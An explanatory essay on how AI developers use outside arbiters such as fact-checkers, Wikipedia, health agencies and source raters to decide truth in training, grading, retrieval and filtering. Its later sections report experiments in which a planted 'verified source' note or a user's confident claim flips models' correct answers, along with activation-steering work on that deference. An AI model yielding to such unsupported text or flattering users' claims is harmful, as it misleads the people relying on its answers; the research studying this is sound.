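# Relying on outside authorities to decide what is true in AI oversight

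## What it means to let an outside authority settle the truth

Companies that build AI systems constantly have to decide whether statements are true when they choose training text, score a model's answers, and stop bad answers from reaching users. No company can investigate every case itself, so developers often take the answer from an outside body, such as a fact-checking organisation, an encyclopedia, a health agency, or a firm that rates news sites. An *arbiter* is an outside body whose statements an AI developer treats as settling what is true. Its ruling on a single claim, such as "false", "supported", or an official recommendation, is a *verdict*. Verdicts go into the developer's *oversight pipeline*, the chain of data, graders, filters, and reviewers the developer uses to judge and correct an AI system.

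### Why a developer needs a source of truth

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the web, which contains many confidently stated falsehoods. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) observed that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They warned that training a model to win clicks could be worse, since it would favour the falsehoods that work best on readers. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes, partly because developers train against them, which requires developers to know which claims are false.

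One could require a model to be honest rather than truthful. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if its statements match its beliefs, and truthful if they match the world. Honesty is hard to test, because it is unclear what it means for a model to believe something. An honesty rule also leaves a loophole, because a system that would benefit from stating a falsehood does best by coming to believe it. Truthfulness avoids both problems, but it requires a standard outside the model, which somebody has to maintain.

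An employee with a search engine can check everyday facts. Checking gets harder as models take on work that few people can follow. Evans and colleagues suggested that, in the extreme case, a human checker might be like a hunter-gatherer assessing the statement that birds evolved from dinosaurs. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Two examples are debate, where models argue opposite sides before a judge, and weak-to-strong training, where a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Relying on specialists' judgments is an older and cruder response to the same shortage of competent checkers.

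### Before chatbots

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) relied on Wikipedia to label 185,445 claims for training and testing automatic claim-checkers. The claims were altered versions of Wikipedia sentences. Annotators who did not know the original sentence marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and "supported" meant supported by Wikipedia. Even with this fixed reference, the annotators did not always agree. Their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best system at the time labelled 51% of claims correctly, or 32% when it also had to produce the right evidence.

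Social platforms, meanwhile, were applying fact-checkers' labels to live content. Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) reported warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content that Americans viewed on Facebook between 1 March and Election Day that year. Fact-checkers could not have examined each of those posts. They ruled on originals, and software found the copies, including images that someone had cropped, blurred or captured as a screenshot. Delegation is practical at this scale because software can apply one human decision many times. Reworded claims were harder to match, and Meta gave the example of "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe". When its software found a new variation of this sort, the company could send it back to the fact-checkers for review.

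### One claim through the pipeline

One example is the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, which is all over the web and has been ruled on by arbiters of every kind. If a developer is building a general chatbot and wants it to handle this claim properly, a verdict can enter at five points.

The developer can first use outside authorities to shape the training data, by dropping pages from sites that a rating company marks as unreliable or by giving an encyclopedia's account of the vaccine more weight than the rest. The model will still be trained on text that contains the claim, because many pages mention it in order to rebut it and no filter catches all the others.

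Next the developer has the model write answers and scores them. The scorer is the *judge*, the person or model inside the pipeline that rates an AI system's output. A developer may use a *classifier* for the job, meaning a model that sorts content into categories, for example misleading or not misleading. Either way the judge needs examples with the right answers marked, and those marks can come from an arbiter. Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2024), in *Truth or Mirage?*, show how this works in practice:

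1. They took passages from the most visited English Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, break each one into short claims.
2. The model then falsified one claim per passage. "Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest" became a statement that most of the Amazon forest lies in Peru.
3. It wrote a paraphrase of the true claims, and a near-identical twin that contained the error.

Scirè and colleagues built about 81,000 pairs of texts from Wikipedia to train graders. They chose Wikipedia for its breadth and frequent revisions, and human annotators checked the quality of the pairs. But the method treats the original passage as true, so a grader trained on the pairs learns to spot departures from Wikipedia. In reinforcement learning, the grader's score becomes the *reward*, the number the model is trained to increase. If the grader marks down answers that link the MMR vaccine to autism,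 the model will give fewer of them.

An arbiter can also step in at a third point, when a user asks about the vaccine. Many chatbots now use *retrieval*, which means they fetch documents to draw on when answering a question or checking a claim, and an arbiter can decide which documents are eligible. NewsGuard (2026), a company whose journalists rate news sites, launched a chatbot in June 2026 that draws its answers only from about 12,000 sources the company considers reliable, which would exclude a site that campaigns against vaccines.

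The draft answer can then pass through a filter. NewsGuard keeps a catalogue of 64,000 false claims that its staff have debunked. It says the catalogue feeds into the chatbot's answers, so that the chatbot cites the debunking where it might otherwise have repeated the claim.

Last, an outside body can check a chatbot's answers after it gives them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff compared the replies to 22 questions with their own benchmark answers. They found many accurate replies, and none that repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions. They also found chatbots presenting outdated figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. If a developer uses such findings to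 correct the next model, the verdicts feed back into the start of the pipeline.

When a model retrieves an outside authority's verdict, it can cite the source in its answer, and the developer can change the list of approved sources without changing the model. If the developer instead builds the verdict into the training reward, users can't see that it shaped the answer, and reversing its effect requires more training.

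### Who serves as arbiter

Fact-checking organisations judge individual claims. Meta's *How fact checking works* describes how they and Meta divide the work, an arrangement that still holds in many countries, although Meta announced the end of its American programme in January 2025. Fact-checkers certified by an international or a European network give a post one of six ratings: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta decides what follows from each rating. It reduces the reach of False and Altered posts most sharply, and rejects advertisements with any of the first four ratings. Its software applies a post's rating to identical or nearly identical posts. Meta generally does not extend the fact-check notice to posts that make a similar claim in other words, reasoning that a small difference in phrasing can change whether a claim is true.

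Encyclopedias cover far more ground, and their coverage doesn't depend on someone flagging a claim. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, alongside Google, as partners for its paid feeds of Wikipedia content. One feed supplies the whole encyclopedia, updated hourly, and another streams changes as they happen. Whatever Wikipedia's volunteers write can therefore reach these companies' products quickly, though the contracts don't prove that any of the companies treats Wikipedia as the final authority. Graders that train on Wikipedia passages are a clearer case of using an encyclopedia to decide what is true.

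When the outside authority is a regulator or health agency, its verdict is usually official guidance it wrote for doctors or the public. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bars videos that pose a serious risk of harm by contradicting local health authorities' guidance, and it lists the claim about MMR and autism as an example. Because the authorities are local, agencies in two countries could give YouTube different verdicts on the same question. YouTube can also change which authorities it relies on. An earlier version of the policy named the World Health Organization alongside local authorities, but the current version does not.

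Microsoft's chatbot Copilot Health relies on outside authorities both for medical content and for the principles used to vet the sources of that content. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health*, the company gives prominence to credible health organisations in 50 countries. Its clinical team verifies them using principles that the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body, established independently.

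Companies that rate sources judge publishers. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. It says its chatbot leaves out any site that scores below 60, promotes provably false claims, or is operated by a hostile foreign power. The company has rated more than 36,000 sources, and about a third of them qualify. The rating is a proxy for accuracy, because a site with a high score can print an error and an excluded site can report something true. Only NewsGuard's separate catalogue of debunked claims contains verdicts on individual claims. Other developers buy both products. NewsGuard's *Microsoft's Copilot* (2024) describes an agreement that lets Microsoft use the ratings and the false-claim data in its Copilot assistant. NewsGuard's own chatbot reached France, Italy, Germany, Austria and Britain in September 2026, according to *NewsGuard brings fact-checking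 chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### The case for delegating

A developer who rejects every arbiter still relies on something, most likely whatever the web repeats most often, and that is easy to manipulate. NewsGuard reports that a single Russian influence operation published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, or about 30,000 articles per claim. It also estimates that leading chatbots repeat false claims on controversial news topics 35% of the time. Some caution about these figures is reasonable, because NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem and the 35% estimate comes from its own audits. But the argument doesn't depend on them, since it requires only that people who want to mislead can publish in bulk.

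The volume of material is another reason to rely on an outside authority. Microsoft says its consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. At one minute per answer, checking one day's answers would take more than 100,000 reviewers a full eight-hour shift. A health agency's guidance on a vaccine can be applied to every question about that vaccine until the agency revises it.

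Specialists also know things that neither the developer nor the model does. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models did poorly alone, but curated evidence could improve their performance. However, the test scored models against PolitiFact's own ratings, so a model lost marks for disagreeing with PolitiFact even if PolitiFact was wrong.

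Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content before and after publishing fact checks on them, and several models gave misinformation at both stages. A specialist's verdict on the open web evidently does little good unless somebody connects it to the model. Even that doesn't guarantee a right answer. Retrieval has made chatbots more accurate, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that they are still not 100% accurate.

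Another argument for an outside arbiter concerns power, and it gets stronger as chatbots improve. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects "virtually all" straightforward factual questions to move to chatbots, which people could come to treat as a "truth oracle", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*. He considers this neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable. If it happens, a company that both runs such a chatbot and privately decides what counts as true will have a kind of influence that no newspaper or encyclopedia has had. An outside arbiter takes over the job of deciding what is true, and can do so in the open. For example, Full Fact, which argues that AI companies should not mark their own homework, published its questions and benchmark answers, so anyone can dispute them.

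Delegation may not transfer much power, because the developer still picks the arbiter, decides what each verdict will do, and can end the arrangement. The arbiter restrains the developer only as long as something obliges the developer to keep following its verdicts. For example, Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026 with less money, according to media reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. The Board objected that the notes often rely on fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

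### What can go wrong

Four worries count against relying on an outside arbiter. If the arbiter and a model have learnt from the same sources, both can accept the same false claim, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Verdicts also suffer from *lag*, the time between a change in the facts or evidence and the change in the verdict a model relies on. YouTube, for example, warns of a delay between new health guidance and its own rules. A third worry is *capture*, in which a government, an owner or an organised campaign gains control of the verdicts for some purpose other than accuracy. Evans and colleagues stressed this danger even while proposing institutions to judge what AI systems say. Finally, an arbiter with an excellent record may still lack *legitimacy* if the people whose questions it settles have no good reason to accept its standing to judge.

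## Deciding which questions to hand over and how much weight a verdict gets

A developer who uses an arbiter still has to decide which claims to send to it and what to do when a verdict conflicts with other evidence. These decisions depend heavily on whether the arbiter makes a claim true by ruling on it or only reports its findings.

### Matters decided and matters reported

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found that the drug did not prevent it, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. Makena was an approved drug for those twelve years because the law gives the FDA the power to decide which drugs are approved. But no agency can make a drug effective by approving it. The FDA could only weigh the evidence on whether Makena prevented premature birth and report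 a conclusion, and for the last few years of the approval the best evidence was that it did not. A chatbot that told patients the drug worked because it was approved would have misled them, even though it would have been right about the approval throughout.

The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), used the word "declaration" for a statement that brings about the fact it states, such as appointing a chairman. A developer can safely defer to an authority's declarations, because the ruling itself creates the fact. The developer can still go wrong by relying on a ruling that is outdated, forged, or from a body with no power over the matter. The US government has officially called the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America since early 2025. That determines the name on US federal maps but not on Mexico's, so a chatbot that gives the official name also has to say whose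 it is.

Many rulings both make a factual claim and decide what happens next. In Searle's example, an umpire reports what happened in the play and also decides whether the player is out. The call can stand even if the umpire saw the play wrongly, because the argument has to end somewhere. Similarly, a fact-checker's "False" rating on Facebook reports that a post's claim is false and reduces the post's reach. A developer who later uses such ratings as training labels relies only on the report. The rating was final on Facebook because Meta had to do something about the post, which doesn't make the fact-checker any more likely to have been right.

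Developers can often split a claim into its two parts before they send it anywhere. "The MMR vaccine is safe and the health agency recommends it" contains a recommendation, which the agency's current schedule settles, and a statement about safety, which only studies of vaccinated people can settle. The agency's statements about safety are usually strong evidence, but an agency can change them when nothing about the vaccine has changed, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did with its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025.

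A model can also attribute a claim instead of asserting it. "The agency considers the vaccine safe" is true if the agency considers it safe, whatever the studies show. This helps in a chatbot's answer, although many readers will take the sentence as an endorsement. It doesn't help a training-data filter, which has to keep or drop each page.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

When an arbiter only reports, philosophers disagree about how its verdict should affect the reasons a person already has. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the verdict should replace those reasons, an idea she calls *pre-emption* and adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. In her view, people may treat someone as an authority if they have conscientiously judged that they will do better at reaching truths and avoiding falsehoods by believing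 what the authority believes than by working the question out themselves. They should then not weigh their own reasons alongside the authority's view.

The best argument for pre-emption is that deferring to someone with a better track record can make you right more often. Suppose a dermatologist identifies rashes correctly more often than a patient does. A patient who always accepts the diagnosis will be right as often as the dermatologist. If she weighs the diagnosis against her own impression, she will sometimes depart from it, and if the dermatologist is more reliable in those cases too, she will be right less often. She also risks counting evidence twice, since the dermatologist has already looked at the rash that gave her the impression. Pre-emption also appeals to developers because users can't argue a model out of a verdict if the model gives their arguments no weight.

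Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. If a religious leader she has good grounds to trust tells her something monstrous, her conviction that it is monstrous is one of the reasons pre-emption removes. Lackey would have people treat experts as advisers instead. An adviser's testimony is evidence, often very strong, that the listener weighs with everything else she knows.

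A defender of pre-emption can answer that the deference was always conditional and should stop once a person has grounds to doubt the authority. But those grounds usually come from what the person knows about the subject. People often discover that a fact-checker has become unreliable because its verdicts conflict with other things they know.

A developer can take something from both sides by dividing the work. The model follows the arbiter's verdict on each claim, while human auditors keep the contrary evidence and use it, along with other tests for picking an expert, to decide whether to retain the arbiter. But auditors need to see the cases where the model had reason to disagree with the arbiter, and a model that never weighs such reasons may not report those cases.

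The track-record argument assumes that an arbiter who is more reliable overall is also more reliable on the claims where the two parties disagree. Much of this dispute depends on that assumption, and some arithmetic shows when it fails.

### The arithmetic of a "false" verdict

Suppose an arbiter calls 90% of false claims false, and also calls 5% of true claims false. A "false" verdict is then 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely if the claim is false as it is if the claim is true. This number is the verdict's *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says how to use it:

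odds that the claim is false after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

If the claim had a 50% chance of being false, the odds were 1 to 1 and become 18 to 1, a probability of 94.7%. If it had a 5% chance, the odds were 1 to 19 and become 18 to 19, or 48.6%. When the arbiter examines a claim and does not call it false, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, and the probability that the claim is false falls.

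| Chance the claim is false, before the verdict | After a "false" verdict | After the arbiter declines to call it false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 48.6% | 0.6% |

Counting claims makes the 48.6% less surprising. If 5% of 2,000 claims are false, 100 are false and 1,900 are true. The arbiter calls 90 of the false claims false, but it also calls 95 of the true ones false. More than half of its "false" verdicts are therefore mistaken, although it judges about 95% of all the claims correctly.

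Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that already look doubtful, so a 50% starting chance that a claim is false may suit their ordinary work. If a developer extends their verdicts to textbooks, or to answers from a model that is nearly always right, that chance is much closer to 5%. The fact-checkers' error rates may also change, because they were measured on claims the fact-checkers chose to examine.

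A developer could add a weaker check, such as the model's own assessment, that correctly labels 80% of false claims and 80% of true ones. This example assumes for now that the model's mistakes are independent of the arbiter's. In the set of 2,000 claims, the model's label differs from 94 of the arbiter's 185 "false" verdicts, and the model's label is correct in 76 of those cases. The model is therefore more accurate on these disagreements, even though the arbiter is much more accurate over the whole set. If the developer marks a claim false only when both checks label it false, the number of errors falls from 105 to 47.

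Pre-emption does better when a claim starts with a 50% chance of being false. If the arbiter calls the claim false and the model disagrees, the odds that it is false are 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. The model's opinion lowers the developer's confidence but doesn't change the decision, and the same is true when the arbiter calls the claim true and the model calls it false. A developer who weighs all the evidence would therefore act the same way as one who simply defers to the arbiter.

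The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Requiring both checks to agree lets through 28 false claims instead of 10. If a missed falsehood does more than about four times as much harm as a true claim wrongly marked false, the developer does better by following the arbiter alone. That could easily be true of drug doses but is unlikely for film release dates.

These calculations support the evidence view, but they depend on knowing the error rates. A model that overrates its own judgment will override the arbiter too often, as Zagzebski warns. If the model and the arbiter learnt from the same sources, the independence assumption fails and the second check adds less. Even so, the 48.6% figure is a good reason to send the claim to a reviewer, though a poor one for deleting a page or penalising an answer.

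### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic has adopted something close to the evidence view. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how it wants its Claude models to behave. They ask Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude can still give a health agency's statement a great deal of weight under this rule, but it is not supposed to treat the statement as conclusive.

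The same document gives reasons for firmer deference. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they think rules make more sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. They are writing about conduct in general, but the same conditions would favour pre-emption in an oversight pipeline. They also want Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. This limits how Claude may act on a disagreement but not what it may believe. It may conclude from the evidence that its overseers are mistaken, and tell them so, as long as it still lets them stop it.

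In the October 2025 edition of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the most scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, the models were to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. These instructions usually agree, but they can conflict when a strong new study contradicts an agency that everyone considers reliable. The model then has to decide whether to give more weight to the study or the agency.

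One example in that edition shows how hard such a rule can be to apply. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves of searching the web and reporting about 6.97 million, which the website Worldometer derived from United Nations data. It marks an answer of 6.11 million, from the 2022 national census, as a violation, reasoning that the knowledge is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, and Paraguay's population could hardly have grown that much in two or three years. It looks more as though two respectable sources gave different estimates. A more recent source would not settle that, and a careful answer would mention both figures.

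OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the edition of 29 October 2026 organises the guidance around five underlying values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A conflict between an official source and the evidence is one such case.

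Both companies present these documents as aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, not a description of how the models already behave. So researchers have to measure how much weight a model actually gives to an authority.

### How far models defer in practice

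In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions. Five were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other three were GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model answered in its own words, once without a hint and once with a short note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". Of the questions a model answered correctly without the note, the researchers counted how many it switched to the wrong answer because of the note.

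In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. The exception, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before, so a capable model need not behave this way. The test included no Claude model, so it can't show how well Anthropic's instruction works. OpenAI had released a newer flagship than GPT-5.4 by July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and that model may behave differently.

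The models evidently responded to how authoritative the note sounded, not merely to its presence. Kumar and Chopra varied the note's wording for the five open-weight models while keeping the same wrong answer. In every model, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and the "verified source" flipped the most, although two intermediate wordings did not always fall in order. A control note, which gave a fact in a matching format, flipped at most 2.9%.

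Some deference here would be reasonable. If a model is 95% sure of its answer and an arbiter with a likelihood ratio of 18 calls that answer false, the model's confidence should drop to about 51%, close to the point of switching. But the note in the experiment did not name its source or give any reasons, and anyone who can put text in front of a model can write the word "verified". The model should therefore give such a note a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless evidence outside the text supports it. The models instead gave an unsupported label the kind of weight that only a source with a checked record should get.

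### Deferring to sources and agreeing with users

Developers already train models against *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user asserts. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models not to change the factual content of an answer to suit the user's stance. This training might not make models more sceptical of sources, since deferring to a source may be a different habit. To test whether it is, Kumar and Chopra replaced the verified source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. Most models followed the source more often than the user, while OLMo-2 treated them about equally.

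That comparison is flawed because "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure". A further test on three open-weight models addressed much of this problem by first identifying the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoting an identical claim. The models still followed the source 20 to 50 percentage points more often. However, only the source was described as an expert, so the gap does not measure the effect of being a source alone.

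The researchers then looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt it produces long lists of numbers, its activations. By averaging the difference between activations with and without a source's endorsement, they obtained a "source direction", a pattern that appears when a source endorses an answer. They found a "user direction" in the same way. To remove a direction they used the formula

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

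where h is the list of activations, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how much of the direction is present in h. With α set to 1, the formula removes all of it. If deferring to sources and agreeing with users were one behaviour, removing either direction should reduce both about equally. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model followed the wrong answer.

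| Model | Source direction removed: following the source | Source direction removed: following the user | User direction removed: following the source | User direction removed: following the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The separation is clearest in GPT-OSS, where removing the source direction made the model slightly more willing to follow a user. It is one-sided in OLMo-3.1, where removing the user direction had no effect on deference to sources, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. The two behaviours evidently share some of the same mechanism. The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 would mean identical. As an interpretation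 rather than a finding, Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction registers the presence of an endorsement, and that a small remainder distinguishes between speakers.

A gentler intervention supports the distinction. The researchers left the prompt unchanged and shifted the activations from the pattern typical of a source towards the pattern typical of a user, instead of removing a whole direction. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of deference in the same three models. The result for OLMo-2 was unclear, because removing a direction linked to the model's general assistant persona reduced its deference to sources just as much. Gemma-4 followed the notes readily, but the researchers found no direction that reliably controlled this behaviour. The evidence for separate behaviours therefore comes from three open-weight models, and the commercial models could work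 differently.

A model can pass every test for sycophancy and still accept a false statement from a retrieved page. Training a model to rank instructions doesn't solve this. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its 2025 Spec let models treat some tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fitted the user's intent and avoided unintended side effects, but that provision is about which instructions to follow. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could refuse to let a document override its instructions and still believe the document's false claims.

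Weakening all deference might also do harm. When the researchers removed a general "authority direction", the share of trivia questions on which Qwen3.5 followed the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%, but GPT-OSS's share fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%. They detected no loss of accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the tests were too small to rule out a loss of several points. They also did not check whether the altered models could still learn from a correct source, which is the reason for having an arbiter.

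Kumar and Chopra recommend measuring both abilities by changing a claim's attribution while keeping the claim fixed, and separately changing whether the claim is correct. A developer can also use ordinary software, rather than the model, for part of the decision. The software can confirm that a verdict came from the arbiter, look up the arbiter's error rates for that kind of claim, and calculate the verdict's weight before the model reads anything.

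## Choosing an arbiter and checking its record

A verdict's weight should depend on the arbiter's error rates, which most arbiters don't publish. A developer has to estimate them, starting with how the arbiter reaches its verdicts. A fact-checker's "false" and a medical panel's "not recommended" result from different procedures, and neither always means that a claim is untrue.

### How the main arbiters reach a verdict

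A fact-checker first has to pick a claim. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) compares how several organisations say they do this. PolitiFact looks for checkable statements that matter, may mislead and are likely to spread. It tries to balance its coverage of the two American parties but pays more attention to the one in power. Snopes follows what its readers search for and ask about. Full Fact keeps to topics of national interest where reference sources exist and its staff have expertise. FactCheck.org asks the speaker for evidence and usually publishes nothing if the evidence is good, so its archive omits many of the true claims its staff looked into.

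At PolitiFact, a reporter gathers documents and data, talks to specialists and proposes a rating, and three editors vote on it. The burden of proof is on the speaker, and the editors judge a statement by what people knew when the speaker made it. PolitiFact can therefore rate a statement "False" just because the speaker had no good evidence for it. If later research supports the statement, the rating was still correct under PolitiFact's rules, but it is a bad training label.

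Fact-checkers' rating scales also differ. PolitiFact has six ratings, The Washington Post's Fact Checker gave one to four "Pinocchios", and FactCheck.org writes up its findings without a rating. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, described rating as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and warned that editors' judgment may shift over the years. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) notes that fact-checkers often revise their assessments together until they reach consensus, so a developer who downloads the final rating can't tell whether the decision was unanimous or close.

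Wikipedia forbids original research and requires that readers be able to check each statement against a reliable published source. Editors must describe competing views in proportion to their prominence in such sources. They keep a public list that rates sources they have argued about, from generally reliable to blacklisted, and settle disputes on a discussion page attached to each article. For medical claims, they prefer review articles and guidance from recognised health bodies. Wikipedia's account of the MMR vaccine therefore rests largely on reviews and agencies that a developer could consult directly, and a developer who treats Wikipedia and one of those agencies as independent sources is partly counting the same evidence twice.

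A regulator bases its decision on the evidence submitted to it. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States sends the FDA its trial data, and the agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists examine them, sometimes with advice from an outside committee. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Under accelerated approval, however, which is how Makena came to market, the FDA can accept an effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must confirm the benefit later. If a developer records only that a drug was "approved", the record won't show which route it took.

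Panels that write medical guidelines often use a method called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence, from high to very low, separately from the strength of the recommendation. The strength of the recommendation also depends on harms, costs and what patients value. A panel can advise against a screening test that detects a disease accurately if finding the disease early doesn't help patients. "Not recommended" would then be a poor label for the claim that the test is accurate.

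### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. whether other experts agree
3. what people qualified to assess experts think of them, including their credentials
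4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Laypeople often can't judge an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers objections and another ignores them. Fact-checkers and Wikipedia do fairly well by this test because they show their sources, and the FDA publishes its reviews of many drugs. Goldman saw that a skilled debater can look more expert than he is. The test has become weaker since Goldman wrote, because a language model can produce a fluent, footnoted argument for nearly anything.

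Goldman also warned against simply counting how many people agree. If a guru's followers would believe whatever the guru said, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. In the previous section's example, a "false" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 18. A second arbiter with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the combined ratio to 18 × 18 = 324, but one that copied the first would leave it at 18. Real fact-checkers fall somewhere between these two cases. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* notes that they sometimes cite each other's work when a claim reappears.

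The International Fact-Checking Network and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network offer credentials for fact-checkers. Their codes require non-partisanship and openness about sources, funding and methods, according to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025). Membership is therefore stronger evidence of a fact-checker's procedure than of its accuracy. The assessors also aren't wholly independent of the fact-checkers, since the Poynter Institute, which set up the international network, took over the fact-checker PolitiFact in 2018.

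All of these bodies have interests of their own. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review, platforms have paid fact-checkers to judge posts by the platforms' own users, and AI companies pay for Wikipedia's data feeds. These payments don't prove bias, but an auditor can use them to decide where to look for it.

Track records are the most useful of the five tests, if the auditor can get them. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can look up on the predicted day. Guidelines allow a similar check because panels revise them. Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations from two American heart associations into the next edition. The panels kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out the rest. Recommendations that lacked the support of several randomised trials were less likely to last. A reversal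 isn't always proof of a mistake, and a panel can retain an error, but few arbiters have a record even this easy to check.

### Whether fact-checkers agree with each other

Without an answer key, researchers have mostly measured agreement between fact-checkers. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Matching claims*, Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Post. Two raters matched the statements by hand and found only 77 that both outlets had checked. These account for 154 of the 1,503 articles, or about one in ten.

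The two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements and close ratings to another 22, according to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*. That makes 64% exact agreement, or 92% if close ratings count. Lim found that the outlets did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but agreed much less in the middle of the scale. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

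κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

FEVER's annotators scored 0.68 on a similar scale, and Lim considered 0.52 much too low for coding in social science.

The larger comparison looks better. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. Software matched 749 of 11,639 claims (6.4%), according to their appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*. The verdicts on 228 of the matched claims (30.4%) initially conflicted, but only one conflict remained after the researchers examined these cases and adjusted for differences in the ratings. Altuncu and colleagues mistakenly describe the 228 cases as 6.5%, which is close to the share of claims that matched.

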